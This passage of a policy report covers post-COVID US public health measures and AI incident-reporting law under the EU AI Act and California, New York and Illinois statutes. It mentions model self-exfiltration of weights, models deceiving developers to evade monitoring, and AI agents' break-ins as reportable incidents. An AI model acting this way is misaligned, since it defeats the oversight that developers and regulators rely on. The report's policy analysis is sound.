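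The revival may not last, because an office with one employee can lose all its capacity when that person is reassigned. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced on November 30, 2026, that Brenner would become acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* covers the announcement but does not name a successor at OPPR.

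### Wastewater surveillance

People infected with the coronavirus shed traces of it into the sewers, whether or not they feel ill or take a test. In September 2020, the CDC launched the National Wastewater Surveillance System to connect local testing sites (Washington Examiner, *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*, 2026). Congress paid for a large expansion through the American Rescue Plan, the COVID-19 relief law of 2021. The CDC expected that money to last five years, until 2025.

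By June 2026 the wastewater testing programme had about 1,300 sites serving 144 million people and tracked influenza, RSV, measles and mpox as well as COVID-19, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). Researchers in Cook County, Illinois, traced a measles signal in sewage to a single patient. After a new coronavirus variant reached the United States in late 2025, scientists found it in the wastewater of about 20 states before anyone identified a patient with it. Each new use gave another group of health officials a reason to want the programme to continue.

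The National Wastewater Surveillance System still had no secure budget. The American Society for Microbiology wrote in *ASM Requests Funding Support NWSS in FY2027* that the system had relied entirely on supplemental funds, which Congress grants outside the regular annual budget. The CDC had passed more than $500 million of these funds to state health agencies and would have nothing left to run the national programme after September 30, 2026. The society was lobbying for more funding, but The Sick Times also reported that the 2021 funds were running out.

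Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that the spending law President Trump signed in February appeared to secure the system's funding for the year. Four months later, Amalia Corby, who handles federal affairs for the microbiologists' society, told The Sick Times that the system had been relying on a "patchwork" of funding and had no budget line of its own. In June, the Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026) described a proposal to cut annual spending from $125 million to $25 million, which might end national tracking of anything beyond seasonal diseases such as influenza and COVID-19.

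Supporters wanted at least $120 million in the 2027 budget. The SEWER Act, a House bill, would provide $150 million a year through 2030, and the Senate has a companion effort called the PREDICT Act. A House spending draft encouraged the CDC to continue the work but named no sum. Congress then postponed the decision in September by passing a stopgap law that keeps the government running at 2026 levels until December 11, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). ADA News confirms the president signed it. Such a law mostly carries the previous year's budget forward, so it offers little security to a programme that had no line of its own in that budget.

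Much of the money had already gone to the states, so it did not all run out at once. Of the eight state health departments that answered The Sick Times, Ohio's had funding until July 2029, and those in Colorado, Massachusetts, Utah and Washington had full funding until July 2027. Most of the eight said all their funding came from CDC grants. Coverage was uneven even before the shortage. California had 80 sites reporting to the CDC, while Louisiana and Mississippi each had fewer than five.

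To fill such gaps, the CDC had paid a company, Verily, to test more than 100 sites directly. The contract was due to end in August 2026, and the agency planned to extend it to mid-September while it arranged a new one. Ladyzhets (2026) warned in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* that a gap between CDC contracts would further restrict the data. The places with the weakest state programmes were therefore also the most exposed to a federal delay.

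CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) was still publishing new figures on October 9, nine days after the supplemental money was due to run out. As of early December, the wastewater monitoring system is still running, but the stopgap funding ends in a week and many state grants end next summer.

### The backlash against emergency powers

During the pandemic, governors and health officials closed businesses, required masks and limited gatherings, often by renewing emergency orders for more than a year. State legislatures responded with laws to stop them from doing it again. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had permanently weakened public health powers by September 2021. In March 2023 The Washington Post put the number at 30 or more, nearly all with Republican legislatures.

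Pennsylvania put its limit in the state constitution. Legislators had voted in June 2020 to end the governor's emergency declaration, but the state's highest court ruled that they could not do so without the governor's approval. In May 2021 voters approved an amendment that ends an emergency after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and lets the legislature end one sooner without the governor's approval. Previously, emergencies could last 90 days, and governors could renew them on their own. Within weeks, legislators used the new power to end the COVID-19 emergency.

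Kentucky limited many emergency orders to 30 days unless the legislature approved them for longer. The governor sued, and in August 2021 the state's supreme court allowed the limits to take effect. Ohio's legislature overrode the Republican governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel state health orders. The law also lets local health boards quarantine only people who have been diagnosed or directly exposed.

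Supporters of the restrictions had a serious constitutional argument, because legislators had written most emergency laws for floods or storms that would be over in days and had not anticipated one official governing much of daily life for a year. Public health groups replied that many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, while an outbreak can double within a week. Time limits seem easier to defend than limits on what an order may contain, since a governor can still act at once and then has several weeks to persuade legislators. Limits on content are more worrying because they apply on the first day and to every disease, including ones much deadlier than COVID-19.

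Opponents of these powers had also prepared. In January 2021 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies model bills to conservative state legislators, approved one to limit emergency powers. Legislators in many states introduced similar proposals that spring, while the closures were still fresh in voters' minds.

The limits in Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Ohio have no expiry date. Undoing Pennsylvania's would require two successive legislatures to pass another amendment and voters to approve it. But in 2022 Indiana's supreme court struck down a law that let legislators call themselves into session during an emergency, because the state constitution gives that power to the governor.

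### Which foundations held

Emergency powers were the least reliable basis for a lasting measure. The duty on laboratories ended with the emergency declaration, and the duty on hospitals would have ended the same day if CMS had not extended it nine months earlier. Expiry dates did help by making CMS reconsider what it needed, and the permanent hospital rule is simpler and covers three diseases. For nursing homes, CMS got the same benefit without losing data because it finished its review before the old duty ended.

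Ordinary law held up well when it placed a duty on organisations outside the government that had something to lose. Hospitals want Medicare's money every year, whatever the public is worried about. CMS can keep their reporting duty in place without an annual vote, although the CDC still needs staff and computers to use the reports.

OPPR had a firmer legal basis than the hospital rule because Congress had created it by statute, yet the office stood empty for about a year while its mandate remained law. The president was responsible for running the office. Congress enforces such a duty through hearings and control of the budget, and both need a majority willing to confront the White House. The wastewater system had no permanent budget, but it produced useful data throughout that year because its trained staff and laboratories were spread across dozens of states and its grants covered several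 years.

The restrictions on health officials have been among the most durable measures of the period, partly because they cost almost nothing to maintain. A law that forbids an official to act stays in full effect without the yearly funding that a testing network needs or the staff that a White House office needs, even after people stop paying attention to it.

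## What must AI companies report under EU law, and when?

The European Union's AI incident reporting duties are part of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states and covers companies that sell there, wherever they are based. The duties don't depend on an emergency declaration and have no expiry date. According to Wei and Heim, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

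The act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels. A provider is a company that develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already have to report under Article 55. In practice, nobody will have to report under Article 73 before December 2027, because a late amendment postponed the rules it depends on.

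### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in a marked-up copy of the act. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
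- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "leads to" mean that the harm must have happened, so the definition leaves out near misses. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour and a doctor notices in time, the provider doesn't have to report it. Other EU laws do cover some near misses. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, makes important companies report incidents that are capable of causing severe disruption, even if they don't cause any. A power company might have to report a near miss on its own network, while the supplier of the AI system that caused it would not have to report it under the AI Act.

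An AI system can cause a reportable incident indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a system as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred in the same form without it, even if a human decision came in between. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment tool discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the people who passed. The Commission would exclude harm that results from users' unexpected errors or from uses the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

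Under the draft, a disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious to qualify. The Commission's examples include permanently lost patient records and a power substation that would take years to replace. A cyberattack that blacked out a city for three days but left the equipment intact might not qualify as infrastructure disruption, but it would qualify on other grounds if someone died as a result. Property damage must make the item unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price.

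It is less clear when companies must report breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Article 3(49) does not require these breaches to be serious, which could bring in a large number of minor cases. The Commission's draft therefore proposes to count only significant interference with people's rights on a large scale. But one of its examples of indirect harm is a single person refused a loan because of a faulty credit score. A bank's software supplier could reasonably conclude from the draft that it must report such a case, or that it need not.

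The uncertainty has already affected the reporting duty for general-purpose models. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

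### The duty on high-risk systems

The act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, education, hiring, credit scoring, policing, migration and the running of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI that serves as a safety component in one of these products can also be high-risk.

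When a serious incident occurs, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law, in the country where it happened. The provider must do so as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day the provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident:

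- 2 days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

Two days is too short to find out why a complex system failed, so the provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The Commission's draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. This rule is important because engineers want to fix a faulty system at once and can destroy evidence in doing so.

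The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. These may include a recall or a ban on sales, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The authority must also notify the Commission immediately. A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

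The organisation using the system, which the act calls the deployer, will often notice a problem first. A deployer such as a hospital or employer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, under the Commission's interpretation the deployer would then take over the provider's duties.

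Many companies will have a lighter duty under Article 73. Providers of Annex III systems who already have to file equivalent reports under another EU law must report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to medical devices. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that decides which areas lose electricity during a shortage. If the software fails and disrupts the supply, the infrastructure reporting rules apply, but if it systematically cuts off low-income areas, the provider has to report under the AI Act.

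This spares companies from reporting the same event twice, but it spreads the evidence across regulators. If one model caused failures at a bank, a hospital and a water company, the reports could go to three different regulators on forms not designed for AI. The Commission has said it will explain later how the reporting laws interact.

Cars and aircraft are outside Article 73 altogether because they have their own safety regimes. EU lawmakers moved machinery into the same group in July 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so the Commission's draft is out of date where it gives machinery as an example of a covered product.

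The amendment also changed where some reports go. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the provider or its representative is located. The same applies to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. OpenAI would therefore report incidents involving a hiring tool built on its own model to the AI Office, while another company that built a hiring tool on the same model would report to national authorities.

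### The duty on general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models at or near the frontier whose failures could do damage across the EU. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days. It relies on the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which was written for AI systems, the finished products that people use, rather than for the models inside them.

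The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies most of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted the code, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign its safety chapter accept the same reporting deadlines of 2 days for harm to infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for most other harms. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within 5 days, including cyberattacks, theft of model weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Article 3(49) does not name any of these events, although they are among the most likely forms of a warning shot.

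The time limit for the first report starts when the company learns that its model was involved, although the Code allows exceptions to its deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects involvement. The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records for at least five years.

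Signatories also have to look for incidents beyond their own logs, for example in police and media reports, research papers and social media posts. They must make it easy for users and for businesses that build on their models to report problems.

The Code requires companies to include data on near misses only when the data reveal a pattern connected to a serious incident they are already reporting. A developer that recorded fifty near misses but no serious incident would not have to report them.

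The Commission published a reporting template for these incidents on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert). It says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may reassure a company's lawyers, but it offers much less protection than a safe harbour, because the Commission has not promised to reduce the fine if the report reveals a violation.

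*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) quotes its complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". No major Chinese developer is on the list.

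Companies that did not sign the Code of Practice still have to report, but without fixed deadlines. If Meta, which did not sign, took nine days to report a theft of model weights, the AI Office would have to show that the delay was "undue". For Google, which signed, the Office would only have to show that the report missed the deadline.

It is also unclear whether developers must report incidents involving models they have not released. The act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but signatories of the Code promise to track serious incidents throughout a model's life. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

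### What lawmakers postponed in July 2026

The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028, for the products in Annex I. The original dates were August 2, 2026, and August 2, 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states agreed on one in May 2026. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, six days before the first original deadline.

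The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on whether technical standards and other support were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, and slow progress on standards will not automatically postpone the rules.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the amendment postponed only the first three sections of the act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections, so the duty does not clearly apply to anyone. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give December 2027 as the start of incident reporting for Annex III systems and August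 2028 for products. The law firm Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties when it described the delay in May.

Some systems may never have to comply. Under Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the new dates, the act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 as long as its provider made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of the delay and the exemption for older systems "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU.

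The exemption was in the original act, but the delay gives companies another 16 months to put Annex III systems on the market before the cut-off. It also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. The effect will depend on what counts as a significant change, since providers update most AI software often.

The duty on general-purpose models was unaffected and has applied since August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, but frontier developers replace them so quickly that this exception covers few of the systems that now cause the most concern.

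### Guidance, authorities and enforcement

The act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission published only a draft, on September 26, and took comments until November 7, according to its consultation page, *AI Act* (European Commission, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have finished it since. The draft is missing examples or explanations in several places. Because the reporting duty itself has been postponed, the delay does companies little harm for now, but they need the final text well before December 2027 to set up their reporting systems.

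Many member states are also behind. In June 2026 only nine of the 27 had fully designated the authorities the act requires, according to the trade news site Forkast. In the other 18, a company might not have known where to send a report even if the duty had started on time.

The AI Office is better prepared. For a year it oversaw the rules for general-purpose models but could not enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information and documents, gain access to models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In late July, the Commission adopted detailed procedures for using these powers, including access to models through their programming interfaces (Sorainen, 2026).

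The office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal information requests to model providers on August 24. Providers whose models carry systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and reports that the office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels could reveal incidents that a company has chosen not to report. By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

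For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the July amendment also lets the office inspect company premises, order companies to preserve documents, and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate. Using all these powers requires specialist staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

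### Was the delay justified?

The best argument for the delay is that the high-risk regime was not ready. Orrick says a major reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. Without them, a company would have had to prove that its system was accurate and secure enough without knowing how regulators would measure either. Forkast puts more weight on the missing national authorities. If the rules had started on time without those authorities, companies could have learned that they could safely ignore the act, and that impression would have been hard to correct later.

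This argument is much stronger for the rules on how to design a system than for the duty to report its failures. A company does not need a technical standard for accuracy to report that a patient has died. Lawmakers could have brought the classification rules and Article 73 into force together, and let the AI Office receive reports for countries that had no authority of their own. They were willing to set different dates for different provisions, since they exempted one paragraph of the classification article from the delay. Early reports would also have helped the people writing the standards, who now have to decide what safe performance means without mandatory reports of how these systems fail.

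A temporary arrangement would have had drawbacks. The AI Office was about to begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and a large number of reports about hiring tools and credit scores could have taken staff away from that work. Companies would also have had to judge which systems were high-risk while the classification guidelines were still in draft. A duty to report only deaths and serious injuries would have avoided much of this burden.

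The delay also shows the limits of protecting a measure by statute. Repealing the AI Act would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of Parliament and the member states, and its opponents would have to defend abolishing it. Postponing part of it required the same steps, but lawmakers who supported the act could vote for a delay as a way to make it work, and the process took about eight months. CISA's unfinished rule has similarly delayed the American cyber reporting law, although in that case the agency missed its deadline rather than legislators changing it.

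The start date for the duty on general-purpose models did not change, but the duty's clearest limits are in a voluntary code. They are therefore easier to revise as the technology changes, but each developer is free to decline them. For high-risk systems, the next difficult period will come in 2027. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same case for more time and cite the earlier postponement as a precedent.

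## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require, and can Congress override them?

In the United States, frontier developers' duty to report AI incidents comes from state law, because Congress has not passed a law requiring it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and define it in almost the same words. Congress could displace all three with a single act, and the House of Representatives has already voted once for something close to that.

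### Who has to report in California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text of the act. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

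Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts about each new model. Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Only large developers face the act's civil penalties, so a start-up that trained a frontier model on little revenue would have to report an incident but would face no fine under the act for failing to.

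The computing power that goes into a model is easy to count, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a very capable model could fall below the threshold. Its developer would not have to report an incident involving that model, even if another of its models was above the threshold. SB 53 only encourages reports for models below the threshold.

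### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

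A developer must report any of these events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

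Deception is the only item on the list that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must report such a theft within five days. SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face incident.

The deception category has an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers provoke models into deceiving them to study how it happens, and a law that treated every success as an incident would discourage these tests. But suppose a company is testing how well a model can hack, and the model hides some of its actions from the company's monitors. The exception probably doesn't apply, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. The company would still have to decide whether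 the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it decided that the episode did not, the state might never learn that the question had come up.

### Deadlines and confidentiality

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. It must give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to, whereas signatories of the EU code must send regular updates and a final report.

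Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but Cal OES or the state attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

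The public will get a summary of incidents through a yearly report that OES must give the legislature and governor starting on January 1, 2027. It will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents OES has reviewed. The State of California's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the report every year with no end date. Anonymity will be difficult, because very few companies train frontier models. If OES received two incident reports in a year, even a brief description might identify the developers, and a summary vague enough to protect them would give other companies little to learn from.

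### Internal use, whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 covers models that a company has not released. A large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This partly answers Peter Wallich's complaint that most AI regulation ignores unreleased models. But OES sees only the company's summary, and the act gives it no power to inspect the model or demand the underlying records.

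Checking what companies report therefore depends heavily on their employees. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not forbid them by contract from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

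Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that this is no substitute for systematic checking. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That seems right for a concealed incident, since only insiders would know about it. A broken public promise is easier to catch, because anyone can compare a company's published framework with what it does.

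A large developer that fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about its risks or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the equivalent maximum in the EU is at least 3% of worldwide turnover. The penalty for breaking a framework also gives companies a reason to promise little, since the act lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each company decide how strict to be.

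### How the California law became so narrow

SB 53 is State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. His first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down, undergo independent audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In his veto message, he accepted the need for safety protocols but rejected "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

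Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risk and others check what they disclose. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* notes that the group also wanted rules that were proportionate to the risk and not so burdensome that they held back innovation.

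Wiener used SB 53 to put the report into law, and then narrowed it to win over opponents. The committee's analysis of September 2025, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, lists the concessions. Legislators:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm;
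- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- made companies' assessments of internal use confidential.

At least one change broadened the bill, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths in the committee's earlier analysis to 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final act. But most of the cuts were to the means of verifying what companies disclose. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it after the concessions.

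*Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the governor's announcement, presents the law as filling a gap left by the federal government and as a model for the country. But Americans for Responsible Innovation quote Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

California passed the law without a major accident prompting it. After the veto of SB 1047, the second bill could reuse definitions that legislators, companies and campaigners had already argued over for a year. SB 1047 would have started the 72-hour limit when a developer learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. California dropped that standard, but New York and Illinois have both enacted it.

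### Keeping the law current

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It must favor definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can check. The review is a sensible protection against the rules becoming outdated, but a weak one, because the department can recommend changes but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

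The definition of a critical safety incident is not on the review list. The legislature can amend it at any time, but no official is required to check each year whether it omits important events. After a warning shot, the definition would probably need attention more than any other part of the act.

SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal reporting standard in place of California's. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. California then treats a developer that declares it will follow the federal standard as complying with the state's reporting section, but a developer that breaks the federal standard also violates the state act. California could therefore give legal force to federal guidance that would otherwise be voluntary. OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard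 becomes weaker, and the state's own deadline then applies again.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's law nearly became a copy of California's. The state legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of it with California's language. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that, after a stalemate, legislators won back some of what Hochul had cut. The most important gain was the 72-hour reporting deadline, which starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Hochul's proposal would have allowed 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

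Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
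| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Reasonable belief that it occurred | Reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
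| First official summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Because the definitions match, companies will usually have to meet the shortest deadline. If a company must report an incident to California within 15 days, it must also report it to New York within 72 hours if the model is in use there. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer that ran an unreleased model entirely in California might have to meet only California's 15-day limit.

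California's wording may also allow companies to delay reporting. A company that suspects its model caused an injury could investigate for weeks before concluding that it had "discovered" a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the reporting clock starts once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if the cause is still unclear.

New York has put more thought into who will run the system. The RAISE Act creates an office that can make rules within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and its contacts for official inquiries. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. This funding should make the office less vulnerable to the budget problems that threatened wastewater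 surveillance after COVID-19, although Governor Hochul or a successor could still leave posts empty.

New York's AI oversight office is very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment on September 21. The registration portal opened on November 10, and developers have until January 1 to register, according to *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). James can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower section like California's.

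The Illinois law includes the independent checks that California gave up. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state senate passed, lets auditors see unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditors check whether a company follows its own framework and the act's disclosure rules, but not whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that promises little could pass easily. Even so, an auditor who can read internal records might find an incident that the company misjudged or hid.

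The three laws work better together than any would alone. Dunne (2026) suspects this is deliberate, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. But each state receives its own confidential reports, and nobody automatically sees all of them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending these reports between states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act allows New York's office to pass reports to other government bodies, so this could begin without new legislation.

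New York may soon go beyond its current law. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors, closer scrutiny of how companies develop models, and possible limits on the computing power they use. The proposal will need a new bill, which Congress could still preempt.

### What the laws need from the people who run them

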